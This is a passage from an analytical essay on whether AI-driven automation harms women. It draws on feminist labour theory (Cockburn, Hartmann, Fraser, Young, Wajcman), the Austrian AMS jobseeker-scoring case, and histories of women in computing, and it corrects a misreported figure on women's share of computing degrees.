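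Employers were more willing to hire women. In Edinburgh they had trained women to replace striking men in 1872, and by the end of the century about 750 women there were competing with male compositors. In 1909 the men began a campaign against them. Three hundred women signed a protest, but the employers gave in to the men, agreeing to take no new female learners until mid-1916 and to let only men operate new typesetting keyboards. If wages alone had decided the matter, the women would probably have kept their places.

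Cockburn also showed how such conflicts can affect the design of a machine. When newspapers computerised typesetting, manufacturers could have kept the compositors' own keyboard layout, and at least one offered it. But most manufacturers and employers thought it economically and politically important to drop it. An ordinary typewriter keyboard let employers do without the compositors' special skill and use typists, most of whom were women and paid less. The compositors understood this, and some felt they were now doing "a woman's job".

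Braverman would see a case like this chiefly as employers breaking the power of skilled workers. Hartmann's theory adds that those workers had used their power against women. Cockburn thought both explanations were necessary, but she could not say whether capitalism and patriarchy were one system or two. In *On The Machinery of Dominance*, Cockburn (2009) recalled that she and other socialist feminists had abandoned the question in the mid-1980s, and wrote that it was still unsettled.

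### Unpaid care as a support of paid work

Mohla and colleagues treat unpaid care mainly as an obstacle to a woman retraining or keeping a job. In an older feminist theory, employers also depend on this work, because workers need meals and clean clothes before they can work, and somebody has to bring up the next generation of workers. A family that had to buy 30 hours of it a week at $15 an hour would need another $450 a week. Because a wife does it for nothing, employers can pay wages too low to cover that cost.

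The Italian feminist Mariarosa Dalla Costa argued in the early 1970s that housework produces profit for employers. According to Hartmann, she wanted women to demand wages for it instead of taking a job and then working a second shift at home. Silvia Federici, who also campaigned for wages for housework, argued in her 1975 pamphlet *Wages Against Housework* that people saw housework as a natural expression of women's love, which made it easy to leave unpaid.

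Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, had been more hopeful about paid work, which he expected to make women economically independent and weaken husbands' authority. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Class and Work*, he thought housework would prevent women's full liberation under capitalism.

Hartmann agreed that housework supports employers, but objected that Dalla Costa had paid too little attention to the husbands who also benefit from it. This difference affects predictions about what AI will do for families. Suppose software shortened everyone's working week by five hours with no loss of pay. Shorter hours would make housework easier to share, but if Hartmann is right, husbands would still have an interest in leaving it to their wives, and many wives would spend the extra hours on it while their husbands rested.

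Labour-process theorists have written much less about the home. Qin and Cheon acknowledge in a footnote that the theory has concentrated on paid work and neglected the work that keeps people able to do it. Political-economy analysis of AI therefore needs the feminist theory as well as Braverman's, because a secretary's job prospects depend partly on the work she has to do at home.

### Why the same machine helps some women and harms others

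In *Feminism Confronts Technology*, Wajcman (1991) also thought that employers and male workers use technology in their own interests, but she doubted that office machines simply deskill women. Studies of deskilling had taken the male craftsman as their model. Typists had never had his control over the work or his position in the labour market, so an account of how workers lose these advantages did not fit their case.

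Wajcman pointed instead to research showing that a machine's effects depend on the worker's existing position. Juliet Webster compared typists and secretaries in Britain in 1989. Word processors relieved the secretaries of routine typing, and they could continue with more varied and responsible tasks. The typists went on doing repetitive work, as they had before.

Barbara Baran's study of American insurance companies shows that the effects can also change over time. The first computers eliminated clerical jobs that women had held, but left the organisation of the industry much as it was. A bigger reorganisation began in the late 1970s, when companies used newer systems to recombine tasks they had split up. By 1983 there was a highly skilled clerical job for women with degrees. Women also took over simplified versions of professional jobs, for considerably less than men had earned. Women without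 degrees had fewer opportunities as the unskilled clerical jobs disappeared.

Baran's findings count against any theory in which employers always gain by dividing work into smaller pieces. They still fit the broader claim that employers reorganise work to save money, and the women's lower pay is consistent with Hartmann's theory. The insurance company's AI system could have similarly mixed effects. A secretary who can move from taking minutes to taking part in meetings, as Deanna Danger did at Vanderbilt, may end up with a better job, while a colleague who only typed the minutes may lose hers.

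Qin and Cheon also write that deskilling is not inevitable. Managers sometimes get more out of workers by giving them some freedom, a strategy that the labour-process theorist Andrew Friedman called responsible autonomy. The way an employer uses AI matters too. Qin and Cheon cite research by Holm and Lorenz, who found that workers at all skill levels had less autonomy when AI gave them orders.

Wajcman also argued that people often consider women's work inferior simply because women do it. Assembling digital watches, for example, takes dexterity, sustained attention and good hand-eye coordination, but employers do not classify it as skilled work. An employer may therefore be able to pay women less without making the job any simpler, so a fall in pay does not prove that the work became easier.

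Wajcman concluded that gender and technology shape each other. People design machines for workplaces where women and men already do different jobs, and the machines then help to preserve the difference. Women were often absent from the fights over a machine's design, which reduced their influence on it. Historians who study only the groups that took part can therefore miss the role of gender.

In *Feminism confronts AI*, Wajcman and Young (2023) update this approach. They use the jobs that women and men hold now to assess how automation is likely to affect women. They also argue that hiring more women will not be enough unless technology companies change their culture and politics. Wajcman had given the example in 1991 of the American space-defence programme, which was recruiting more women but had not changed its aims.

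### Which premises have evidence

Some of Mohla and colleagues' premises are better supported than others. Hardly anyone disputes that companies develop most commercial AI to make money, but the same is true of almost everything companies sell, so this explains little by itself.

Employers use AI to screen applicants and monitor staff, and AI developers buy data work through platforms. Mohla and colleagues go further and write that the industry is shifting work from ordinary employment to platforms, but they give no figures for how many jobs have moved. They also say that researchers have not established whether enough new jobs will replace the old ones.

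The claim that women start from a weaker position is the best supported, because occupational segregation and unequal care work are well documented. The claim that AI will harm women more than men is less certain, because it is mostly an inference from theory. Mohla and colleagues cite a forecast of the jobs at risk and a survey of crowd workers, which cannot show whether women left other jobs. Their only historical example is a fall in women's share of computing degrees. The inference is a reasonable basis for deciding what to study, but it cannot establish the size of the effect, or even that it has happened.

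### Whether profit explains the difference between women and men

The profit motive can predict the opposite of what Mohla and colleagues expect. If software saves *h* hours of work a year, the worker earns *w* an hour and the software costs *c* a year, an employer gains by replacing those hours when:

*h* × *w* > *c*

Suppose software costs $10,000 and saves 500 hours of work. An employer who would otherwise pay $30 an hour for that work saves $15,000 in wages and comes out $5,000 ahead, while one who would pay $18 an hour saves only $9,000 and loses $1,000. Other things being equal, employers automate better-paid work first, and women's low pay gives their jobs some protection. The nineteenth-century employers of Cockburn's printers, for example, bought typesetting machines to avoid paying expensive craftsmen. The protection is much weaker when software costs a few hundred dollars a year,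 because it can then pay for itself at either wage.

The pursuit of profit can also lead employers to open jobs to women, as it did in Edinburgh until the men's union intervened. A public hospital doesn't seek a profit, but a tight budget gives it much the same reason to do without secretaries. Hartmann herself thought that a society could replace capitalism with socialism and remain patriarchal. So profit explains why many employers look for savings, but not why those savings should come at women's expense.

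Mohla and colleagues have a good reply, though they do not spell it out, which is that their argument combines profit with the division of labour. Suppose a company moves 100 women and 100 men, each earning $30,000 a year, onto identical contracts with no paid leave. Over the next year, 20 of the women and five of the men take three months off to care for a child or a sick parent. Each loses $7,500, so the women lose $150,000 in total and the men $37,500, although the company has treated everyone alike. Cost-cutting has an unequal effect because the women were doing more of the care.

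This version of the argument is also easier to test. If it is right, automation and insecure contracts should harm women less where women and men do similar jobs, or where the state provides childcare and paid leave. Mohla and colleagues similarly write that women find it harder to stay in work in countries without public healthcare or social security, but they do not compare countries.

However, the reply attributes women's greater losses mostly to the division of labour, so whatever keeps women in the vulnerable jobs becomes part of the explanation. Braverman named two things that maintained the sex barrier in offices, and one was hiring practice.

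## The case that the two cannot be separated

Because hiring practices can help keep women in secretarial jobs, some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that the two sides describe one problem, and that neither can solve it alone. The argument owes much to the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who developed her theory in the 1990s, when the political left was divided over whether to concentrate on economic inequality or on respect for women and minorities. *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics* (Fraser, 1996) calls this choice a false antithesis.

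### Fraser's two kinds of injustice

Fraser (1995), in *From Redistribution to Recognition?*, distinguishes economic injustice from cultural injustice. Economic injustice includes exploitation, poverty and confinement to badly paid work. Cultural injustice includes demeaning stereotypes, invisibility, and having to live by norms that suit somebody else. She calls economic remedies "redistribution", which covers reorganising the division of labour as well as transferring money. She calls cultural remedies "recognition", which can mean giving more respect to people a society looks down on, or changing the categories it puts them in.

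Fraser then imagines a spectrum of groups. At one end is the working class as orthodox Marxists describe it, whose troubles all come from the economy. At the other end are gay men and lesbians, whose troubles, in her simplified picture, come from other people's contempt. Women are in the middle. The economy leaves them with most of the unpaid work at home and many lower-paid occupations outside it, while the culture values what it considers feminine less than what it considers masculine. Fraser thinks neither problem is just a side effect of the other, but they reinforce each other, because employers and governments build sexist norms into their institutions, and women with little money or time have less chance to change those norms.

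The bias-centred critique concerns redistribution as well as recognition, so redistribution is not the subject of political-economy analysis alone. Stereotyped pictures of secretaries are a matter of recognition, but biased hiring affects who gets a job and an income, and Fraser herself classes affirmative action for women as a form of redistribution.

Her other distinction fits the AI debate better. "Affirmative" remedies correct an unfair result and leave alone the arrangement that produced it, while "transformative" remedies change the arrangement. Affirmative action gives women a fair share of jobs but does not alter "the nature and number of those jobs". The same is true of an unbiased ranking of job applicants. Applied to the insurance company, her scheme produces four kinds of remedy:

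| | Affirmative | Transformative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redistribution | Rank women and men fairly for the existing posts | Share paid work and care equally between women and men |
| Recognition | Give more respect to secretarial work as women's work | Stop thinking of any job as women's work |

On this view, critics who want to audit the ranking and critics who want to reorganise the work both favour redistribution but disagree about how far it should go.

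### How one remedy can undercut another

Fraser argues that the remedies often interfere with each other, which gives her theory practical consequences. For example, feminists who want to abolish the gender division of labour are trying to make gender matter less, while those who want more respect for women's particular qualities are drawing attention to gender.

In *Feminist Politics in the Age of Recognition*, Fraser (2007) gives examples of both kinds of damage. A large American welfare programme gave money to poor families, most of them headed by lone mothers. But many voters did not regard raising children as work, so they saw the mothers as getting something for nothing, and in the 1990s the government abolished the guarantee of support. No-fault divorce caused harm in the other direction. It improved women's legal standing but left some of them poorer, though Fraser acknowledges that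 researchers dispute how much money they lost.

Her example of a remedy that avoids this is comparable worth, a campaign for equal pay between jobs done mostly by women and jobs done mostly by men when they require equal skill and responsibility. It raises wages by challenging the belief that women's work takes little skill, so the economic and cultural changes happen together.

Automation creates a possible drawback to comparable worth that Fraser does not discuss. In the earlier example, the company had no financial reason to automate the $18-an-hour job, because the software cost $1,000 a year more than it saved. If the company accepts that the work deserves $24 an hour, the same 500 hours cost $12,000, and the $10,000 software now saves money. A raise that secretaries win through greater respect could therefore lead to some of them losing their jobs, unless they also win a say over what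 the company automates.

### Young's objection and Fraser's answer

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that Fraser had created much of this conflict by dividing injustice into two kinds. In *Unruly Categories*, Young (1997) asked why there should be only two. She had earlier named five: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Powerlessness, for example, concerns both a person's place in the division of labour and the respect she receives, so it doesn't fit either of Fraser's categories.

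Young also argued that most movements want recognition as a means to economic equality. She wrote that women will go on doing most of the unpaid care unless people recognise what the work is worth. She also discussed feminists' disagreement over whether employers' policies on leave and working hours should ignore gender or make allowances for the many women who look after children or elderly relatives. Making allowances may entrench the division of labour, but ignoring gender lets employers go on favouring men. Young accepted that this was a real dilemma, but pointed out that both policies are ways of redistributing.

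She proposed judging institutions instead by how they distribute goods, how they divide labour, who makes the decisions, and whether the culture supports people's self-respect. At the insurance company, decision-making should be judged separately because the managers could pay the secretaries well and rank them fairly, and still buy the AI system without asking them.

Fraser replied that Young had misread her. She had meant culture and economy as two perspectives on any part of society, including a wage or a welfare payment, rather than as separate parts of it. She thought the categories should be judged by how much they explained, not by their number. She also thought the conflicts were real. Activists might sincerely hope that recognition would lead to economic change, but somebody had to ask whether that was likely.

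Young is right that "redistribution" is too broad if it covers both a tax credit and a reorganisation of all paid and unpaid work. But she underrates how useful Fraser's distinction is. An analyst who treats pay and respect as a single thing cannot notice a case like the $24 wage, where improving one puts the job at risk.

### The loop between workplaces and systems

The best-known version of the argument in AI research concerns technology companies. West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) argue in *Discriminating Systems* that the shortage of women and minorities in AI companies and the bias in those companies' products are two versions of the same problem. At the time, women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. West (2020) developed the argument in *Redistribution and Rekognition*, whose title combines Fraser's terms with the name of Amazon's facial-recognition service.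 The article describes a feedback loop between discriminatory workplaces and discriminatory systems, and argues that statistical methods alone cannot deal with the inequality these systems amplify.

The loop can pass from the workplace to the product in two ways. One is through the data, as when Amazon trained its recruiting tool on CVs that came mostly from men. The other is through the developers, who may not notice a fault that doesn't affect people like them.

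The evidence for the route through data is better. In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Bo Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers build programs to predict people's mathematical performance, and randomly varied the data and guidance the engineers received. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved them. A mixed team may therefore help, though not because the women on it are individually less biased.

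In a 2019 talk for the series Disrupting Disruptions, West said that the loop was "not just like a one to one cycle" and that a lot went on in between. One of her examples involved Uber, which asked drivers to photograph themselves to prove their identity. The software had trouble recognising transgender drivers, and some who were locked out of their accounts had to drive for hours to sort it out in person. The software's bias did so much harm because Uber had made passing the check a condition of working. An attempt to improve such software also did harm. According to West, a researcher collected YouTube videos of gender transitions without the consent of the people in them.

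Bias and the organisation of work are also hard to separate in pay. In 2019 Google announced that it had been underpaying more men than women in a junior engineering role. West and colleagues object that the comparison covered one level of one job and left out bonuses and shares. It also did not account for "underleveling", which means hiring a woman into a more junior grade than her skills qualify her for. Suppose a company hires two equally skilled engineers, a man at a grade that pays $150,000 and a woman at a grade that pays $120,000. Everyone within each grade earns the same, so a comparison by grade shows no gap, although the woman earns $30,000 less than the man.

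West and colleagues therefore recommend much more than testing software. They want companies to publish pay for every role by race and gender, include contract and temporary workers in their equal-pay goals, and give those workers more ways into permanent jobs. They also want developers to ask whether they should build certain systems at all.

### What fairness measures inherit

Philosophers of distributive justice ask how a society should share out goods such as income and opportunity. The fairness measures used in hiring address a similar question about a single good, for example whether women and men get the same share of interviews. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that these measures inherit both the ideals and the limits of theories of distributive justice. Feminist philosophers had already pointed out those limits, and Kasirzadeh relies mainly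 on Young.

Young's alternative was structural injustice, in which many people and institutions together put a group at a disadvantage, even though most of them are following accepted rules. Suppose the insurance company cuts a secretary's hours and she applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model rejects everyone with an income as low as hers, and it rejects creditworthy women no more often than creditworthy men. The bank has treated her fairly by the measure of equal opportunity. But her income is low because her occupation is shrinking, and she can't take a second job because childcare would cost more than she would earn. Her employer, the bank and the nursery have all behaved normally, and an audit of the bank's model would not cover how their decisions combine.

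Kasirzadeh concludes that fairness research should take such structures into account, and calls the result "responsible algorithmic fairness". But it is hard to decide what the bank's developers should then do. Lending to people who can't repay would leave them worse off, and developers can't make nurseries cheaper. Young held that everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. That may be true, but it leaves any one person with little to do. Naudts (2024) tries to make the idea more practical by drawing on Young's account of democracy. He proposes procedures that would let people communicate their needs and experiences within digital systems and have others take them seriously.

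Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein are more concerned with the people who make the data. Their 2020 book *Data Feminism* sets out seven principles, which include examining power, considering context and making labour visible. They argue that concepts such as "bias" and "fairness" tend to keep existing power in place, because they locate the problem in individuals or technical systems. They prefer terms such as "oppression" and "equity", which direct attention to history and unequal power. In *Data Feminism for AI* (2024), they applied the principles to AI and added two more, on environmental impact and consent.

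Making labour visible is an example of what Young meant by recognition as a means to something else. If a company names the people who labelled its data, it may become harder to pretend that the system runs by itself, and easier for those workers to demand better pay. Fraser's question still applies, though, because a company can name the workers without paying them more.

### The King's College London framework

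Seo and Chung apply the idea to the whole labour market. They argue that most research on AI and jobs either ignores gender or considers only how exposed women's occupations are. In their framework, the gender bias that AI picks up from existing data and the unequal division of unpaid care both affect all four levels.

| Level | What Seo and Chung describe | What it could mean at the insurance company |
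| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | Women use generative AI less, partly because they rate their own skills lower, see more risks and have less free time | A secretary with children never learns the new system |
| Organisation | Managers encourage men more to use AI, and women who use it face harsher judgement | A secretary who does learn it gets less credit than a male colleague |
| Occupation | Employers see "supporting" work as easier to replace completely | Managers automate the minutes before they consider their own reports |
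| Labour market | Employers are more likely to cut part-time, fixed-term and other insecure jobs exposed to AI | The temporary secretary goes first |

Seo and Chung expect the effects to be worst where these levels coincide. This claim is more useful than "AI harms women" because a researcher could test it by comparing secretaries on permanent and temporary contracts, who are equally exposed to AI.

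Other parts of the framework are harder to test. Seo and Chung write that employers consider devalued work more replaceable, but also that much of women's work, especially unpaid care, attracts too little investment for anyone to build AI to support it. Each claim may be true of different work, but unless the theory specifies which work will be automated, it can explain rapid automation and no automation equally well. They also cite the ILO when describing female-dominated jobs as twice as likely to be replaced, but the ILO's figures are for exposure, as Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report* (2026) correctly states.

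The most striking evidence is at the level of the organisation. Seo and Chung describe a study in which British evaluators saw identical AI-assisted CVs. The evaluators were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's, and more likely to doubt her trustworthiness, but they took a man's use of AI as a sign of initiative. The ratio alone does not show how many women would suffer, because "twice as likely" could mean 4% against 2% or 60% against 30%.

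A separate experiment, which Oguz Acar and colleagues described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. They asked 1,026 engineers to assess the same piece of computer code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The reduction was 13% when they believed the author was a woman and 6% when they believed it was a man. The engineers were not deciding on anyone's pay or promotion.

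If the same thing happens in real offices, no audit of an AI system would find this bias, because the prejudice is in the colleagues. It would also affect the division of labour. A woman who expects the penalty has a good reason to avoid AI, and her manager may later choose a man for the new job because he has more experience with AI. Training courses for women would not remove the penalty, and might expose more of them to it.

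### The Austrian jobseeker score

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, provides the most detailed real case to which both critiques apply. In 2018 it published the outline of a statistical model that would sort unemployed people into three groups. The AMS planned to use these groups to decide how much help each person received, and staff would be able to change a person's classification.

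The model predicted two things about each jobseeker. The short-term prediction was the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within the next seven months, and anyone above 66% went into the high group. The long-term prediction was the chance of at least 180 days of such work within two years, and anyone below 25% went into the low group. Everyone else went into the middle group.

The AMS built many versions of the model for jobseekers with different records. One published equation for the short-term chance started from a constant of 0.10 and added or subtracted a number for each characteristic. Being a woman subtracted 0.14. Having care duties subtracted another 0.15, but only for women. Being over 50 subtracted 0.70, and a completed apprenticeship added 0.28. A standard formula, the logistic function, then turned the total score *s* into a probability:

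*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Take a man whose age, education and work record give him a score of 0.75, and two women who match him in everything else:

| Jobseeker | Score | Predicted chance | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man, with or without care duties | 0.75 | 67.9% | High |
| Woman without care duties | 0.61 | 64.8% | Middle |
| Woman with care duties | 0.46 | 61.3% | Middle |

A bias-centred critic sees unequal treatment in a model that gives two people with the same qualifications different scores because of their sex, and that does not lower a father's score for his care duties. Johannes Kopf, one of the heads of the AMS, defended the model by saying that it reflected the real labour market, where women did have lower chances. He may have been right as a matter of prediction, but some of those lower chances presumably resulted from employers' discrimination, and the model recorded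 them as a characteristic of the woman. The employment service could have used the same figure as evidence against employers.

A critic of welfare cuts looks first at the purpose of the groups, which was to let the AMS concentrate its expensive support, such as training courses, on the middle group. People in the high group would probably find work without it, and people in the low group would mostly get cheaper counselling from outside organisations. The social scientist Doris Allhutter and four colleagues examined the system in a 2020 paper, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, whose subtitle describes it as a way in which "austerity politics are made effective". They also criticised the bias and showed how closely it was tied to the policy. The designers had chosen to predict who would find a job soon, so the people facing the greatest obstacles looked like the worst investment.

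The purpose of the groups also complicates the charge of bias. In the table, the two women's lower scores put them in the group with the best access to training. If the AMS had deleted both gender terms, they would have joined the man in the high group and perhaps lost a course. A lower long-term score would have had the opposite effect on a woman who fell from the middle group to the low one, because she would have lost support. The overall effect on women depends on how many were near each threshold and what the AMS gave each group, so it cannot be determined from the coefficients.

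The courts have dealt mainly with data protection. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, finding that it lacked a sufficient legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, partly because AMS staff would make the final decisions. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that a score could count as an automated decision if staff relied on it heavily enough, so the lower court had to examine how much the score would influence them.

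### Where to act first

Saying that both matter can be a way of avoiding a choice. West and colleagues make twelve recommendations without saying which should come first, and Seo and Chung end with questions to ask at every stage of adopting AI. Fraser was more definite in 1995, favouring socialism in the economy together with a culture that no longer divided people into two fixed genders. But she admitted that this was far from most women's immediate interests. It also would not help an employment service or an insurance company decide what to do this year.

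The claim does have consequences if it means that a remedy's effect depends on what else changes. The Austrian case supports this version, since nobody could tell whether equal scores would help women without knowing how the AMS planned to spend its money. It also suggests that the spending plan was a better place to start than the scores. If the AMS had offered people in the low group as much training as people in the middle group, a lower score would have harmed women much less, whereas deleting the gender terms would still have left a low group with little support and many women in it.

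Hiring can be different. Suppose 20 of the insurance company's secretaries would like better jobs there. Only five have been able to take the necessary course, but 15 could do so if the company paid for childcare. A qualified woman has a 20% chance of promotion under the present biased ranking and would have a 40% chance under a fair one. The expected number of promotions is then:

| | Biased ranking | Fair ranking |
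| --- | --- | --- |
| No childcare (5 qualified) | 1 | 2 |
| Childcare (15 qualified) | 3 | 6 |

A fair ranking alone adds one promotion and childcare alone adds two, but together they add five. The remedies are inseparable in the sense that each is worth more when combined with the other. The company can still compare them, and if it can afford only one, childcare does more good. If correcting the ranking costs very little, the company should probably do that at once and save up for childcare. The order could change with different numbers. If 15 secretaries had already taken the course, a fair ranking would add three promotions, while childcare would add at most one under the biased ranking.

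People who think the two problems are inseparable therefore still need to measure them separately. They also need to know how many better jobs there are. The table assumes that the company has at least six better jobs to fill. If it has only one, it can promote no more than one secretary, whatever it does about the ranking or the childcare.

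## Have earlier machines changed which work women do and what it pays?

It is easier to judge how many good jobs a machine leaves, and whether women get them, when employers adopted it long ago. Critics who start with the division of labour expect employers to use machines to make women's work cheaper, and men to take over women's work once it pays well. Historians have found clear examples of both, but also of machines that gave women harder and more interesting work. The best-known story, in which men pushed women out of programming, is partly wrong.

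### The women who programmed ENIAC

A "computer" was originally a person who did calculations. During the Second World War, the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory recruited about 200 women to calculate firing tables, which gunners used to aim. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) describes how they worked out a shell's position for every tenth of a second of its flight. Kathleen McNulty, one of the women, recalled that the equation had about fifteen multiplications and a square root. Each trajectory took between twenty minutes and several days, depending on the method. McNulty had a degree in mathematics, but the laboratory gave her a "subprofessional" grade, the same grade it gave Lila Todd, who supervised other computers.

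Men had done these calculations in the First World War. By 1942, engineers at the government's aeronautics agency felt that repetitive calculation wasted their education, and they admitted that the "girl computers" were faster and more accurate than they were.

The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, America's first electronic computer, to do the army's calculations automatically. In 1945 six of the women learned to program it. They had no manual, so they studied the wiring diagrams to work out how it operated. One of them, Betty Jean Jennings, said they could trace faults as well as the engineers or better, almost to the individual vacuum tube. That year they also ran a problem that used a million punched cards for physicists designing a thermonuclear bomb.

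ENIAC took over the arithmetic and left the women with more difficult work, which Light concludes would be hard to call deskilling. But the army still classed programming as clerical. It paid slightly better than other clerical jobs but had much less prestige than building the hardware, which was men's work. When the army presented ENIAC in February 1946, its press releases credited three men and did not mention the women. The *New York Times* reported that the machine had solved in 15 seconds a problem that would have taken a trained man several weeks, but left out the time the women had spent setting up the problem.

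Women programmed ENIAC because the army already employed women to do the calculations by hand, so the new job was segregated as the old one had been. The work could have gone to men, who operated another early computer, the Mark II, at a navy proving ground.

Some of these women lost their jobs soon afterwards because the war had ended, not because a machine had replaced them. By 1946, for example, the National Bureau of Standards had given most of its vacant computing jobs to men returning from the war. Other employers kept hiring women. At the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, most of the programmers on the computer project between 1946 and about 1951 were women.

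### How Britain kept computer work cheap

The British government was the country's earliest and largest user of computers, and it relied on women to operate, program and test them. These women belonged to a class of civil servants called the Machine Grades, whose treatment the historian Mar Hicks describes in *A Feature, Not a Bug* (2017). When the government introduced equal pay in the mid-1950s, after a long campaign by women trade unionists, it left these grades out and renamed them the Excluded Grades. It argued that women had done the work for so long that their lower wage was now the market rate, although its books still listed higher pay scales for men. So many women worked in these grades that most of the government's female employees did not get equal pay.

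Hicks's book *Programmed Inequality* explains why the campaign for equal pay for equal work did so little for them. Everyone in the class was a woman, so they had no male colleague whose pay they could claim. An auditor looking for unequal treatment within the class would have had no men to compare them with.

Private employers could be equally open about the savings. In *Britain's Sexist Campaign to Sell Computers*, Hicks quotes the chief accountant of England's largest paper-bag manufacturer, who in 1965 told office managers to employ female clerks wherever possible because they cost less than men and might be just as good.

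But saving money doesn't explain what happened when computer work gained prestige. In 1959 a woman who was running a government computer installation without the formal title trained two men with no computing experience. They became its managers, and she became an assistant below them. A manager who cared only about cost would have kept the lower-paid expert in charge. Her supervisors praised her ability in private but thought a woman unsuitable for a post that might involve managing men. In *Sexism Is a Feature, Not a Bug*, Hicks connects such cases to managers' discovery that computers could help them control work and workers. This fits Hartmann's view that the pursuit of profit creates jobs but does not determine who fills them.

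A shortage of programmers gave women better opportunities in the mid-1960s, but once the shortage eased, the government went back to replacing women with less qualified men. Hicks also blames this policy for the collapse of the British computer industry by the 1970s. The policy clearly wasted skilled staff, but it is harder to establish how much it contributed to the collapse, because British manufacturers were also competing with the much larger IBM.

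Employers can also use job grading to hold down women's pay without any new machine. A 1923 American law required equal pay for equal work in the federal civil service, but only in Washington, D.C. The economist Anderson compared women's pay relative to men's in Washington with that in federal offices elsewhere, before and after the law. Women's relative pay within each job title did not improve, and departments moved women into lower-quality positions. So when women's pay falls behind after a machine arrives, the machine may not be the cause.

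### Did men take over programming?

Ensmenger (2010) argues in *Making Programming Masculine* that programming in the United States "began as women's work" and that men had to make it masculine. He starts with "The Computer Girls", an April 1967 article in *Cosmopolitan*, which said that more than 20,000 American women were already programmers and that employers wanted 20,000 more. Companies were so short of programmers that one New York firm tested prisoners at Sing Sing. Employers often gave aptitude tests to all their staff, so even a stenographer had a chance of becoming a programmer.

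In Ensmenger's account, men who wanted programming to be a respected profession then built up degree courses, professional societies and certificates, and these helped to make it a male occupation. According to a Stanford University summary of his research, the aptitude tests may also have favoured men, because they relied on mathematical puzzles and men could get the answers through college fraternities and other all-male clubs. Employers also used personality tests whose developers believed that good programmers showed "disinterest in people". This part of the history supports the bias-centred critique, because an unfair selection test could help to turn an occupation male.

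But women's share of programmers was rising at the time. Misa (2021), in *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing*, used first names to identify women on membership and conference lists covering more than 50,000 people. In 1948 the new professional society for computing, the ACM, had 27 women (7.6%) and 330 men among the members whose names he could classify. Women's share stayed at about 10% or less until around 1960. Over the next two decades, women rose to between 12% and 20% of attendees at meetings of several computer users' groups. The 1970 census put women at 22.5% of the computing workforce, and by the mid-1980s the figure was 38%. It fell only after that, to 27% by 2011.

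Misa found no systematic evidence for the claim, often made in popular accounts, that women were 30% to 50% of skilled computing staff before the 1980s. Men therefore could not have taken over a mostly female profession in the 1960s. Research by the historian William Vogel, reported by the IEEE Computer Society, supports this conclusion by showing that the number of women in American computing almost tripled between 1971 and 1985.

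Misa's lists may miss many women like those Light and Hicks describe, because employers probably sent senior staff to conferences more often than badly paid machine operators. His data are also American, so they don't contradict Hicks on Britain. But anyone who still argues that there was a takeover in the 1960s needs better figures than the ones Misa replaced.

Misa's own explanation for the later decline is cultural: personal computers, video games and films about male "nerds" changed the image of computing in the 1980s. He offers this as a subject for further research, and it can't be tested with his lists of names.

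### The mistake about women's degrees

Mohla, Bagh and Guha rely on the takeover story in *Thinking beyond Bias*. They write that equal numbers of men and women were interested in coding careers in 1974, but that women's share of computing degrees "dropped significantly to 37.1%" between 1981 and 1984. But US government degree statistics (NCES 2022) show that the share rose to 37.1%, its highest level ever.

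| Academic year | Bachelor's degrees to men | Bachelor's degrees to women | Women's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973–74 | 3,976 | 780 | 16.4% |
| 1980–81 | 10,202 | 4,919 | 32.5% |
| 1983–84 | 20,416 | 12,023 | 37.1% |
| 1985–86 | 27,208 | 15,129 | 35.7% |
| 1993–94 | 17,528 | 6,999 | 28.5% |
| 2003–04 | 44,585 | 14,903 | 25.1% |
| 2008–09 | 31,213 | 6,779 | 17.8% |
| 2020–21 | 81,921 | 22,953 | 21.9% |

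Mohla and colleagues cite Light for their figure, but Light's article is about the 1940s and gives no degree statistics. The mistake may come from a magazine article, Thompson's *The Secret History of Women in Coding* (2019), which mentions the same study finding equal interest in coding and then correctly reports that women's share of graduates rose to 37.1%. A careless reader could take the equal interest to mean that women had started at 50%.

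The correction also weakens the argument Mohla and colleagues base on the figure, that women lost their place in computing as it became more important to the economy. Between 1974 and 1984, the number of computing degrees grew almost sevenfold, employers were desperate for programmers, and women's share more than doubled. Growing economic importance therefore can't be enough to drive women out. The share did fall later, so they could still argue that women lost ground, but they would need to explain why the decline began in the mid-1980s and not a decade earlier.

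The same statistics suggest a different economic explanation, that women leave computing faster than men when the field contracts. Between 1985–86 and 1993–94, degrees awarded to men fell by 36% and those awarded to women by 54%. After the dot-com crash, between 2003–04 and 2008–09, the falls were 30% and 55%. Women's numbers recovered after each slump, but their share has never returned to its peak. The figures don't show why women left faster. They might have been less confident of finding a job, or had more attractive alternatives, such as medicine and law.

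Computer science enrolment may have begun to shrink again. CRA, an association that surveys university computing departments, found that women earned 25.1% of bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2025. But in the departments it has tracked since 2020, total enrolment fell by 4.1% that year, and the number of women enrolled fell by 6%. One year of data is not enough to tell whether the earlier pattern is returning.

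### Typesetters and office workers

Cockburn's study of printers shows how much workers' bargaining power can matter. The new keyboards suited lower-paid women typists, but the London compositors' union was strong enough to keep the machines for its members at first. The human computers at the army's laboratory had no such protection, and their work was still graded as clerical even after it became harder than the compositors' new work.

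The compositors' protection did not last. In 1986 News International moved its London newspapers to a new plant in Wapping and dismissed about 5,500 striking print workers. Newspapers increasingly had journalists and advertising staff type straight into the computer. Typesetting largely disappeared as a separate job, so women typists could not take over most of the compositors' jobs.

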